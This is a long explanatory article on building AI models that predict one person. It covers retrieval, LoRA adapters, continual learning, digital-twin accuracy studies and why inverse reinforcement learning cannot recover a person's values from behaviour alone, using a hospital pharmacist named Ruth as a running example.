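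Another approach is to tell the model what kinds of information to pay attention to. *PersonaFactor* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,018 examples of personalised tasks and reduced the reasons why an answer suited someone to 13 general factors, such as the person's goals, practical constraints and existing knowledge. For each request, the system picks the relevant factors and adds them to the retrieved history. It judges a factor's relevance by how much less probable a draft answer becomes when that factor is removed. Retrieval with these factors beat retrieval alone on every reported measure, across four benchmarks and four models. The remark about Ruth's father would fall under "practical constraints". But the factors only guide the writing of the answer, so they can't help if the search missed the remark.

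According to Gwern, the memory features of commercial chatbots are much cruder than this, usually "laughably simplistic" notes that hold facts like "lives in San Francisco". He is a critic arguing for something more ambitious, and these products change quickly. Such a note could record that Ruth is a hospital pharmacist with an elderly father, but the assistant would still have to connect her father with the job.

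### Training on her records

With fine-tuning, the assistant doesn't have to look anything up. The penalty that training reduces is the same as in pretraining, but the average is over the T tokens of Ruth's own messages and transcripts:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(w_t | w_<t).

Changing every weight for every user would be expensive, so most systems use *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. Take a layer with a weight matrix W of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction, so the layer uses

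W′ = W + BA,

where B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. The correction has 2 × 4,096 × r weights, or 524,288 if r is 64, which is about 3 per cent of the original. At two bytes per weight it takes up a megabyte. *SpecSteer* (2026) uses this rank, with a correction in every linear layer and five passes over each user's data. Together, the corrections form an *adapter*, which software can load for Ruth and remove for the next user.

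The formula gives every token equal weight. Almost every sentence Ruth writes shows something of her style, such as her greetings, her sentence length or her habit of apologising. The remark about her father takes up only about 16 tokens out of 31 million, so it contributes roughly one part in two million to the penalty. The adapter can therefore reduce the penalty far more by learning her style than by learning this fact.

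*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) reports a failure that fits this reasoning. Each synthetic person in the study had their own adapter. The adapters captured each person's style without disturbing the underlying model, but when a fact about the person was missing, they confidently made one up. In the paper's words, "we trade catastrophic forgetting for confabulation". If someone asked why Ruth refused the first job, such a model might invent a reason, saying in her voice and with her usual apology that she couldn't leave her team in the middle of an audit. People who know her would find this more convincing than the same mistake in a chatbot's ordinary style. The paper suggests the asymmetry could also protect privacy, since an adapter may carry someone's style without revealing their private facts.

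A model also generalises poorly from a fact that appears only once. In 2023, researchers described the "reversal curse", in which a model fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" often fails when the question starts from B. Ruth's case is harder because the remark doesn't mention the job, the refusal email doesn't mention her father, and only the date connects them. If the software cuts her records into separate training examples, the two may never appear in the same one.

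The usual remedy is to rewrite the fact in many forms before training, such as a statement, a question and answer, or a diary entry. The synthetic text in Gwern's token budget can make an existing fact about Ruth learnable in this way, though it adds no new ones. But a model must first connect the email to the remark, and searching five years of records for such connections could take a lot of computing power.

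Repetition can also cause overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training examples instead of the pattern behind them. After five passes over Ruth's two refusals, a model might reproduce the wording of the old emails and treat a third refusal as nearly certain, although two cases can't justify that much confidence. Engineers guard against this by holding back some records, say the latest month, and stopping the training when predictions on those records get worse. A month of messages is a good test of Ruth's style but probably contains no job offer, so the check could miss this mistake.

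Some researchers use a second network, called a *hypernetwork*, to produce the adapter. It trains on many users, then reads a new person's profile or records and produces an adapter without further training. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) argues that this saves computation, since ordinary training has to go through each user's entire history repeatedly. The saving hardly matters when ample computing power is available for one person. A hypernetwork might still help Ruth because it has learned from other people how someone's records relate to what they write. But an adapter made from a written profile can't contain anything the profile left out, including the reason for her refusal.

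*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) also includes a simpler way to learn from other people. It first trains one adapter for everybody and then uses that as the starting point for each person's own. (Fine-tuning can even leave out the person's own data, as in a model in the next section that learned from other participants in the same study.)

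### Adding new text without losing the old

Ruth's records grow every day, so an adapter from last year would know nothing about last night. Gwern wants to update the weights continuously, through a technique called *dynamic evaluation*. The model predicts each new piece of text x_t, compares the prediction with what Ruth actually wrote, and immediately takes a small training step:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η ∇L(x_t; θ_t),

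where θ stands for the weights, ∇L is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Since the prediction comes before the training step, each new email also serves as a fair test of the model. Over several years, this would produce a long record of how well the model predicts her.

The model uses the same weights for everything, so a training step that makes today's text more probable can make older text less probable. After thousands of steps, the model may have lost something it learned earlier, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Freezing the original weights and updating only the adapter protects what the model learned about language and pharmacy, but new updates can still overwrite older contents of the adapter, such as the remark in the kitchen.

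The standard remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training. Suppose that each night the model trains on Ruth's speech from that day and an equal amount drawn at random from the past five years. That is one day's worth out of about 1,800, so the remark would come up once every five years on average. Replaying a hundred times as much would bring it back about every 18 days, but replay would take a hundred times the computation. Replaying only the important records more often would take less, but something would have to judge in advance which records are important, just as with a written profile.

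Replay also means that the system has to keep Ruth's records after training on them. Keeping them makes some corrections easy. If she says that the assistant has misunderstood her reason for refusing, the software can quickly edit one line of a profile or delete one stored record. Correcting the adapter is harder because the mistake isn't stored in any single place. The surest way to remove it is to go back to an earlier version and train again without the text that caused it.

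### Gwern's case against frozen weights

Gwern argues that a model with frozen weights can't become a good personal model, however much text it receives. One reason he gives is the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. Some models can take in a million tokens, which is about two months of Ruth's speech or one day from her camera. He calls retrieval a "bandaid" for this problem.

His deeper objection is that pretraining teaches a model to solve a large family of problems, and the model uses its input only to identify which of them it is facing. Even incorrect examples can help it do this. If the person is unlike anyone the model learned about in pretraining, more examples won't help, because the model has no suitable solution to find. Longer reasoning would soon stop helping too, since a model that cannot learn keeps the same flaws. He cites research on board games in which search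 helped a frozen model less and less compared with one that kept learning.

Much of his evidence is his own experience. He reports that giving a chatbot 100,000 tokens of his writing doesn't make it write like him, and that GPT-3 seemed to understand him better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026. But he also says that training on human feedback flattens chatbots' style, and notes that companies deliberately stop them from imitating writers. Either could explain the failure even if frozen weights impose no limit. A fairer test would use a pretrained model that was never trained to be a chatbot, and compare how it performs with his writing in its input and after fine-tuning on that writing.

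His argument also depends on how unusual the person is. It is plausible for the voice of an eccentric essayist, but a daughter who turns down a job to stay near her frail father is a common story, and a frozen model has certainly seen many versions of it. The model should draw the right conclusion easily once the fact is in its input. Results from Okite and colleagues support this for simple facts. All four of their frozen models gave suitable answers about 95 per cent of the time when the input stated the fact outright. Ruth's assistant is more likely to fail because it never finds the remark than because it misunderstands it.

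### Combining the methods

In the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) expects combinations of the methods to work best, using the model's input for the immediate situation and training for stable, long-term preferences. She argues that limits on the input force systems to summarise a user's history and lose detail, and that prompts change a model's surface behaviour more easily than its reasoning. This is her judgement rather than a measured result.

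Researchers combine retrieval and fine-tuning in several ways. *Fast and Accurate* (2026) describes the fullest combination, which trains an adapter on a user's entire history and also builds a searchable store from it. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) compares an adapter alone with the same adapter plus either one retrieved record or a written profile. A comparison method in the hypernetwork study trains one adapter on many users, always with examples from the relevant user in the input. That adapter learns to use personal records rather than learning about any particular person. It might narrow the gap between 0.744 and 0.954, where models were given the right conversation but didn't draw the conclusion.

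For Ruth, it would be sensible to use each method for what it does best. An adapter could make the assistant's emails sound like hers. A profile could add the line about her father to every request, with a date and a link to the original recording. The store would keep her exact words, along with what she told her sister. The software could also require a supporting record for anything the assistant says about her reasons, which would catch the invented audit.

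If the adapter and the records disagree on a question of fact, the system should usually trust the records, because someone can check them. This rule doesn't settle which of Ruth's own explanations to believe. The store contains one she gave in the kitchen and another she gave to her sister, and they support different replies to the hospital.

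## How closely models now predict a particular person

The assistant meets the prediction standard only if its forecasts match what Ruth does, however it stores her records. Nobody has tested this on a person recorded for years. Apart from the betting accounts in BehaviorBench, the best evidence comes from volunteers who spent a few hours answering questions, and it mostly concerns their survey answers. These studies still give a fair idea of how much a model learns from a known amount of material about one person and where its forecasts go wrong.

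### What a two-hour interview adds

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built digital twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked for about two hours with an automated interviewer, which followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and generated its own follow-up questions. It first asked for their life story. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words, roughly half of what an average person says in a day.

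The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes to politics, religion, family and other topics. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and played five short games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. An early analysis used GPT-4o, and the latest version of the study uses the much newer Claude Opus 5.5.

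For each survey question, the researchers gave the model some material about a participant, without the answer to that question, and had it pick an answer. These are the shares of exact matches over 150 questions:

| Basis of the forecast | Exact matches (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 35 |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7 |
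| Demographic facts | 60.4 |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3 |
| The interview | 69.4 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 |
| Interview and survey answers, after fine-tuning on other participants | 75.2 |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5 |

Demographic facts such as age, race and political leaning improved predictions by only about one point over giving everybody the most common answer. The interview and the survey answers each added about nine points to that, and together they added twelve.

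The figure of 75.2 per cent comes from a different model, Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 69.0 per cent before training. The researchers fine-tuned it on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the test questions, then tested it on other people. The same training with only demographic facts reached 62.2 per cent, so learning how people usually answer would not have been enough. The model probably learned how what people say about themselves relates to the answers they choose. In terms of the three-part split of error, it had been using its evidence badly before training. Ruth's assistant could improve in the same way on questions that many other people have answered, but no one has a thousand other pharmacists' replies to this hospital to train it on.

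Decision trees, an older method that doesn't use a language model, reached 72.6 per cent when they could learn from other participants' answers to the same question. Claude's real advantage is that it reached 72.8 per cent without those answers, because most decisions in a person's life don't come with data on how other people decided.

The interview could have been much shorter. When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The remaining fifth, about 24 minutes, preserved three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographic facts. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, so how participants spoke contributed little.

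A likely reason is that the interview is relevant to only some of the questions. Participants answer about one in ten outright during the interview, and what they say gives some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, a participant who mentions studying full-time probably has no supervisor at work. More talk about the same subjects would presumably not help much with the remaining half.

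Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations like these, but they had already collected the data and done the first analyses by then. The interviews aren't public, so it's hard for outsiders to rebuild the twins and check them.

### Why test-retest agreement is not a ceiling

A model can score higher than the 79.5 per cent in the last row of the table. That figure is test-retest agreement, which measures only how well a person's first answer to a question predicts their second.

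Suppose Ruth has an 80 per cent chance of saying yes each time someone asks whether she would choose pharmacy again. Any two of her answers have a 68 per cent chance of agreeing, because both are yes 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are no 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A model that always guesses yes is right 80 per cent of the time. Her own earlier answer is a less accurate predictor because one time in five it is a no.

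The same reasoning gives limits for any question. Let p_k be the probability that she gives answer k, and let m be the largest of these probabilities. Then

agreement A = Σ p_k², and best possible accuracy = m.

No p_k is larger than m, so A is at most m × Σ p_k, which is m. Because m² is one of the terms that add up to A, m is at most √A. The best possible accuracy therefore lies between A and √A. These limits also hold for averages over many people and questions. With agreement at 79.5 per cent, a model that knew everybody's tendencies perfectly would score between 79.5 and 89.2 per cent on the survey. Claude scored 72.8 per cent, which is 7 to 16 points lower.

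This assumes that the two answers are independent and that the person's tendency stays the same for two weeks. If people remember and repeat their first answers, agreement comes out too high. For example, someone who tosses a coin to choose between yes and no, then repeats that answer from memory, will agree with herself every time, but no model could have guessed her first answer more than half the time. If people change their minds between the two sessions, agreement comes out too low.

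Test-retest agreement is a useful benchmark, but it can be above or below the true limit on a model's accuracy. Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by it, which turns 72.8 per cent into 92 per cent and makes the model look nearly perfect. On the pharmacy question, the same calculation would give a model that always guesses yes a score of 118 per cent.

Park and colleagues also scored their forecasts against the answers from the second session. Accuracy fell from 72.8 to 70.7 per cent for forecasts based on both the interview and the survey, by 0.9 points for the interview alone, and by 1.6 points for the survey alone. Answers from one sitting probably share something temporary, such as a mood or a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, and a twin built from them partly reflects that. With five years of records, a model could better separate Ruth's passing moods from her settled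 views.

### The same people, asked something new

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) reports a much weaker result. It starts from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Each person spent nearly two and a half hours answering, over four sessions.

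*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first twins built from this dataset had an average accuracy of 71.7 per cent, or about 88 per cent of the participants' test-retest agreement. Peng and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Some of the studies used unpublished material, so their results couldn't have been in the model's training data.

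Each twin consisted of GPT-4.1 with one person's earlier answers in its input. The researchers measured accuracy by closeness:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale.

They also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. It is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

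| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The difference between 0.748 and 0.746 could easily be chance. The correlation in the third row isn't zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to the difference. A correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

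Giving a model more than 500 of a person's answers, to make a "twin" of that person, changed the model's answers surprisingly little. On average, a twin's answer was 25 per cent of the scale away from the person's, 17.5 per cent away from the answer the model gave with no personal information, and only 13 per cent away from the answer it gave with demographic facts alone. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

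To test whether a better method could have found more in the same data, the researchers took the outcomes with the most participants and trained XGBoost, a standard statistical model, on up to 650 people's real answers to each one. The correlation between its predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29. This suggests that much of the error came from missing evidence, and that a personality test contains little information about whether someone will share an article. But 650 examples are few for a method that has to choose among hundreds of questions, so a stronger method might find more.

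Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with Twin-2K-500. The twins could reproduce an experiment's average effect but did little to predict which people would differ from it. Shuffling the twins among the people they represent would not make a forecast of the average any worse. This may be fine for market research, but Ruth needs a model that predicts her less accurately when given a colleague's records instead of hers.

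### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Personal material raised accuracy over demographic facts by twelve points in one study and by a fifth of a point in the other. This is partly because the studies scored answers differently. The first counted only exact matches, while the second gave credit for near misses, so on a scale from 1 to 7, an answer of 6 where the person said 5 scored 0.83. Under that scoring, a model can do well by staying near the middle. If people's answers were spread evenly over the seven points, a model that always said 4 would score 0.71, which leaves little room for personal material to improve the score.

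Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background, who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while a model given all their data might answer 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, so they are equally accurate, but only the second shows which person feels less in control. On the actual question, full data raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

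The correlations in the two studies also measure different things. Park and colleagues calculate a correlation across questions for each person, and Peng and colleagues calculate one across people for each question. Suppose Ruth and her husband both rate honesty at 9 out of 10 and punctuality at 6, but one rates fame at 1 and the other at 2. A model that predicted 9, 6 and 2 for every adult would have a nearly perfect correlation across questions for both of them, but its predictions would not show how they differ.

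A model can get a high correlation across one person's traits just by knowing that people in general score higher on some traits than on others. In Park and colleagues' personality results, a model given only demographic facts had a correlation of 0.73 across a person's five traits, but its average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as if it had given everyone the sample average. With interview and survey answers, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell to 0.47, so the personal material did help. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations across people and across questions for the same twins. Most of the correlations across people were below 0.30, while those across questions were medium to large.

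Knowledge about people in general is useful to an assistant, which can predict without five years of audio that Ruth would prefer a higher salary to a lower one. But the correlation across people is the better test of whether recording her was worthwhile.

A stronger base model could also explain some of the gap. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) quotes an earlier version of the interview study, in which the twins reached 74 per cent of test-retest agreement with demographic facts and 86 per cent with interview and survey answers. In the latest version, these ratios are about 76 and 92 per cent. If the two versions are comparable, the newer model improved by about 2 points with demographic facts and about 6 with personal material. However, Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither did better overall than GPT-4.1 at its best setting, which reached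 a correlation of only 0.23.

The biggest difference is probably how closely the test questions resembled the data each model was given. When Claude had to predict what someone thought of sex before marriage, its input could include that person's view of sex between young teenagers. GPT-4.1 had to predict opinions on hiring by algorithm from answers to personality tests and reasoning puzzles.

Kinzinger and Hartmann provide the best evidence for this explanation because they used measures like those of Peng and colleagues on test questions close to the data used to build the twins. Their twins represented 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly household survey that asked each person more than 900 questions in 2023. They tested the twins on 183 further questions from the same survey. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent. The best correlation across people was 0.59, about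 three times as high as in the 19 new studies, even though Kinzinger and Hartmann used only open models that a company could run on its own computers. The survey covers work, family, consumption and the use of time, where one answer often implies another, as having no job implies not working on Saturdays.

Adding more of each person's answers made the models more accurate, but the gains shrank. The researchers sorted the questions by how much people's answers varied and added them a quarter at a time, starting with the most varied. Most of the gain came from the first three quarters. With all the questions included, the models were more accurate when given the raw questions and answers than when given a written portrait of the person.

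On this evidence, Ruth's assistant should be good at predicting whether she will swap a shift, because its records contain a hundred similar requests. The records are less useful for predicting her answer to the job offer, because neither of the two offers she refused earlier involved moving to another city or becoming chief.

### New topics and changes of mind

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a model learned from and those it is used in. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this harms forecasts of one person's opinions. A chatbot interviewed people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what may be built where), asking each person 8 to 20 questions on a topic. After quality checks, 54 people remained in the data.

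The models had two tasks. One was to infer what the person currently believed, such as whether more reliable technology would make them more favourable to cameras. The other was to predict how their opinion would respond to a new condition. For example, what if the cameras' footage were kept for only two days and checked only after something had gone wrong? On this second task, a forecast counted as correct if it was within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale. These are the results for GPT-4o, in per cent:

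| What the model received | Current beliefs | Response to a new condition |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 58.5 | 39.8 |
| Another person's interview on the same topic | – | 39.3 |
| The person's own interview on another topic | 58.6 | 44.6 |
| The person's own interview on the same topic | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 84.8 | 85.7 |

An interview about a different topic barely helped models infer a person's current beliefs. A model could not apply what it learned about someone from a conversation about healthcare to their views on cameras. Li and colleagues conclude that models match details within a topic instead of forming a picture of the person that holds across topics. The interviews were short, so a longer record might transfer better, and people may not be very consistent across policy questions in the first place. But the result is discouraging,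 because a personal model is attractive mainly for predicting what Ruth would think about something new.

In forecasting how people would respond to a new condition, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 68.6 per cent, only 10.4 points above the 58.2 per cent scored by always giving the most common answer. That strategy did far worse on the study's other measures, such as the direction of the change. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

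A longer interview helped little, if at all. Going from five questions and answers to the full set raised accuracy on current beliefs by 5.2 points, though with so few people this could partly be chance. Accuracy on responses to new conditions never changed by more than one point. For 43 per cent of the combinations of person and topic, the length of the interview made no difference.

The models' main fault was predicting that people would stay as they were. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether an opinion would change only 49 per cent of the time, but it got the direction of a change right 89 per cent of the time. Similarly, an assistant might have learned that Ruth dislikes long commutes and still fail to predict that an offer of two days a week at home would settle the matter for her.

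The last row of the table is not a human ceiling, for the reasons above, although Li and colleagues describe it as one. It is also based on only 13 people, since 18 of the 54 came back and five of those failed a check on their demographic answers. For current beliefs, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 90 per cent. The changes of mind were answers to hypothetical questions in a single session, so they are weak evidence of how opinions develop over years.

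Time can also cause a shift if a model doesn't take it into account. Zhang and Ma had twins answer questions from a survey that ran during the Covid-19 pandemic, and varied what the models knew about the date and current events. The models usually recognised the dates and events, but this hardly affected their forecasts. For DeepSeek V4-Flash, accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 in every condition. The same indifference in Ruth's assistant could lead it to treat a remark from 2022 like one from last week. (An assistant that acts for her would also create new situations through its own mistakes, but that is a problem of acting rather than prediction.)

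### Twins that are too rational

The interview study's one clear failure was in predicting how participants played five games, in which they decided how much money to keep, share or entrust to somebody else. Their decisions affected what they earned. The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's average error was 0.27 when it had demographic facts and 0.29 when it had interview and survey answers, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21.

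Fine-tuning the model on other participants' data reduced the error to 0.24, but only because the model gave almost everybody the same answer. So a two-hour interview about someone's life, plus their answers to a long survey, did not help the model predict how generous or trusting that person would be with real money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake.

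They trace the failure to *hyper-rationality*, models' tendency to answer more rationally than people do. In the games, Claude's choices were closer to those that would earn the most money, and personal material didn't reduce this bias. After fine-tuning, the smaller model erred the other way by contributing too much.

Zhang and Ma found the same tendency in twins built from Twin-2K-500. In one task, people repeatedly guess which of two outcomes will come next, and the best strategy is always to choose the more common one. Only 30 per cent of the human participants did so, but every model did. In another task, people estimate how many African countries there are, and an arbitrary number should pull their estimates towards it. The twins mostly ignored the number and gave the correct answer, 54. Qwen 2.5 Max's twins did so 99.95 per cent of the time, whatever the person they were imitating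 was likely to know.

A third task tested omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. In a scenario about a vaccine with some risk, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse it. For the five models with reported figures, the twins' refusal rates ranged from 0.2 to 9.4 per cent. This bias matters for Ruth because declining a job leaves things as they are. A twin that underestimates how strongly people prefer to do nothing may compare the salaries, titles and prospects and predict that she will accept, even though she has declined twice.

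The twins sometimes show human biases, but they may be reproducing published results rather than predicting anyone's behaviour. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, in which people tend to stay with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed it strongly in a famous version of the experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model had read about the famous version.

More advanced models may eventually lose this fault. In tests by Zhang and Ma, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 well-known effects, while five other models reproduced between five and seven. But Gemma 4, another recent model, reproduced the fewest.

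Twins know more and reason better than their owners, so Peng and colleagues suggest that the twins may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies. This makes some sense for Ruth's assistant, which could tell her that it sees no good reason to decline. But the games show the danger of this approach. A participant who gives half her money to a stranger hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and a model that would have kept it all is more rational only if money is all she wants.

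Park and colleagues propose adding observed behaviour to what people say about themselves. In earlier work they cite, a model predicted people's later behaviour from a passive record of their everyday computer use, and its confidence matched how often it was right. This is the best argument here for recording Ruth instead of interviewing her. If her bank statements show that she lends money to friends and never asks for it back, they may reveal more about her trust in people than anything she told an interviewer. Nobody has yet tested whether such records improve predictions of how people play the games.

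### Forecasting years ahead

Most of these forecasts concern what someone would say or do now. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whole lives. They turned the records of each of 65,606 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel into a list of dated events of 20 kinds, such as starting a job, marrying, having a child, receiving a diagnosis or dying. They then fine-tuned a language model with 24 billion weights on 80 per cent of these lists and tested it on the rest.

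Given a person's history up to some point, the model correctly predicted the next kind of event 61.6 per cent of the time. It predicted both the event and the person's age when it happened 35.3 per cent of the time. XGBoost, the best of the older methods, scored 58.2 and 15.0 per cent, so the language model was only slightly better at predicting the event alone but more than twice as accurate at predicting both. Accuracy was lowest for people in their twenties, when events are frequent.

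Some of these events are easy to predict. The start of military service is almost always followed by its end. When the records didn't show that someone had retired early, the researchers added a retirement at 67, and a model can learn that rule.

In a harder test, the model had to predict the rest of a person's recorded life, 23 years on average. The overlap between the kinds of event it predicted and those that happened was 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match. Turning the predicted sequence into the real one took about eight changes, compared with 20 or more for the other neural networks. Many lives include jobs, a marriage, children and retirement, so predicting the same typical life for everyone would also partly match reality. The model's predictions of when a particular kind of event would next happen were wrong by 4.2 years on average.

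Even these figures may overstate the method's accuracy. The researchers split the data by person rather than by date, so the model could learn from other people's records what happened in later years, including any recession that cost them their jobs. A model forecasting Ruth's next decade would have no records from those years to learn from. The model also produces a single future with no estimate of how likely it is, and Liu and colleagues think it needs a measure of uncertainty before anyone uses it for individual decisions.

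The panel followed some people for decades, but through yearly questionnaires, which leave out nearly everything a recorder would capture. A new job for Ruth would appear as one line with a year and an occupation. The two jobs she declined would not appear, because declined offers are not among the 20 kinds of event.

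## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person values

Even perfect predictions of Ruth's behaviour might not show an assistant what she wants. They could establish that she would decline the job, but not whether she would be protecting something she values or losing her nerve again.

The same problem comes up with Ruth's groceries, where the stakes are lower and there are more records. Ruth eats dessert on 19 evenings out of 20, and about once a week she says she wants to stop. The assistant orders the groceries, so every week it either buys ice cream or leaves it out. After five years it can predict almost perfectly whether she will eat dessert on a given evening, but those predictions don't show whether buying the ice cream helps her.

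The usual formal approach to such questions is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer a reward function R that would explain a person's behaviour. The behaviour is represented as a *policy*, written π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting from a reward function and finding the behaviour that earns the most reward. If the inference worked, the assistant could use R to choose well for Ruth in situations she has never faced, and to avoid repeating her mistakes.

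The inference needs an assumption about how people get from R to π. A common one is *noisy rationality*, which means that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × V(a)),

where V(a) is how much option a is worth to the person. If β is zero, they choose at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably they pick the best option. With β set to 1, eating dessert 19 times out of 20 implies that dessert is worth ln 19, or about 2.9 units, more to Ruth than going without. By this reasoning the assistant should keep buying ice cream, and her wish to stop counts for nothing.

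### Rescaled rewards and untested choices

Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, a problem researchers call *unidentifiability*. The mildest form comes from the choice of units. In the job example, asking for time was worth 10 to Ruth, accepting 6 and declining 3. Doubling these numbers and adding 5 gives 25, 17 and 11, and a rational person would make the same choices with either set. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) compares this to counting money in dollars or cents, and removes the ambiguity by rescaling every reward function so that the best outcome scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

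A related explanation is that Ruth's reward function is constant, meaning that she cares about nothing. Every choice would then be equally good for her, so this explanation fits any record of her behaviour. Amin and Singh set it aside because an observer normally believes that the person wants something.

Behaviour can also be ambiguous because the person never had to choose between two things. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to one square, x. Some of these paths pass through another square, y. The agent might care only about x, or it might also get a smaller reward at y. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one of the rearranged mazes, the agent prefers y if y is at most four steps away and x is at least 11, which shows roughly how much it values each.

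An experimenter who can set up any environment can provably recover an agent's whole reward function, apart from its units. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of outcomes, keeping the preferred one each time until only the best is left, then finds the worst in the same way. For each remaining outcome, the experimenter offers a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Those odds give the outcome's value on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

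The number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of outcomes and ε is the error allowed. With 1,000 outcomes and an error of one part in 100, about 27 experiments would be enough. However, each experiment means observing what the agent would do in every situation in an environment. Ruth makes one choice at a time, so she would need up to about 9,000 choices, many involving gambles with the best and worst things that could happen to her. An assistant could ask her about some of these choices hypothetically, but it couldn't arrange for her to face them.

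The proof also assumes that the agent always does what is best by its own reward function. If Ruth habitually eats whatever sweet thing is within reach, offering her more kinds of dessert will only produce more examples of the habit.

### When the person may be irrational

Dropping that assumption makes the problem much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things, a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is whatever turns the person's values into behaviour, including all their biases, weaknesses and habits. Together they produce the policy:

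p(R) = π.

The observer sees only the person's behaviour (π) and has to work out both what the person values (R) and how they turn those values into actions (p). To isolate this difficulty, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π completely and can therefore predict what the person would do in any situation.

At least four explanations fit Ruth's evenings:

| What Ruth values | How she turns it into behaviour | What the assistant should buy |
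|---|---|---|
| Evenings with dessert | She does what she values most | Ice cream |
| Evenings without dessert | She does what she values least | No ice cream |
| Nothing | She follows fixed habits that have no connection with her values | It makes no difference |
| Evenings without dessert | She chooses sensibly, except when something tempting is close | No ice cream |

Most people would pick the last explanation, partly because Ruth says she wants to stop. But what she says is also behaviour, and each of the other three explanations can account for it. A rational dessert lover might say it because it pleases her husband. Someone who always does what she values least might say it because she hates saying it, and in the third case saying so is another habit.

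For any policy, we can define a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is. Every reward function then fits the behaviour when combined with this planner. So observing behaviour can't rule out any reward function unless we also assume something about the planner.

How costly could a wrong guess be? Suppose that the kind of evening Ruth values is worth 1 to her and the other kind −1, and that she eats dessert exactly when there is ice cream in the house. If the assistant buys it and she values evenings without dessert, the regret is 2, the highest possible. It could hedge by buying ice cream with probability q. Its regret is then 2(1 − q) if she values dessert and 2q if she doesn't. Whatever q is, one of these is at least 1, which is half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem with the same bound: for any way of acting, some reward function makes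 the regret at least half the worst possible. (Their introduction calls the potential regret "near-maximal", which is stronger than the bound.)

### Why simpler explanations do not help

Scientists face a similar difficulty, since endless theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simplicity doesn't eliminate the second explanation in the table, even though that explanation seems contrived.

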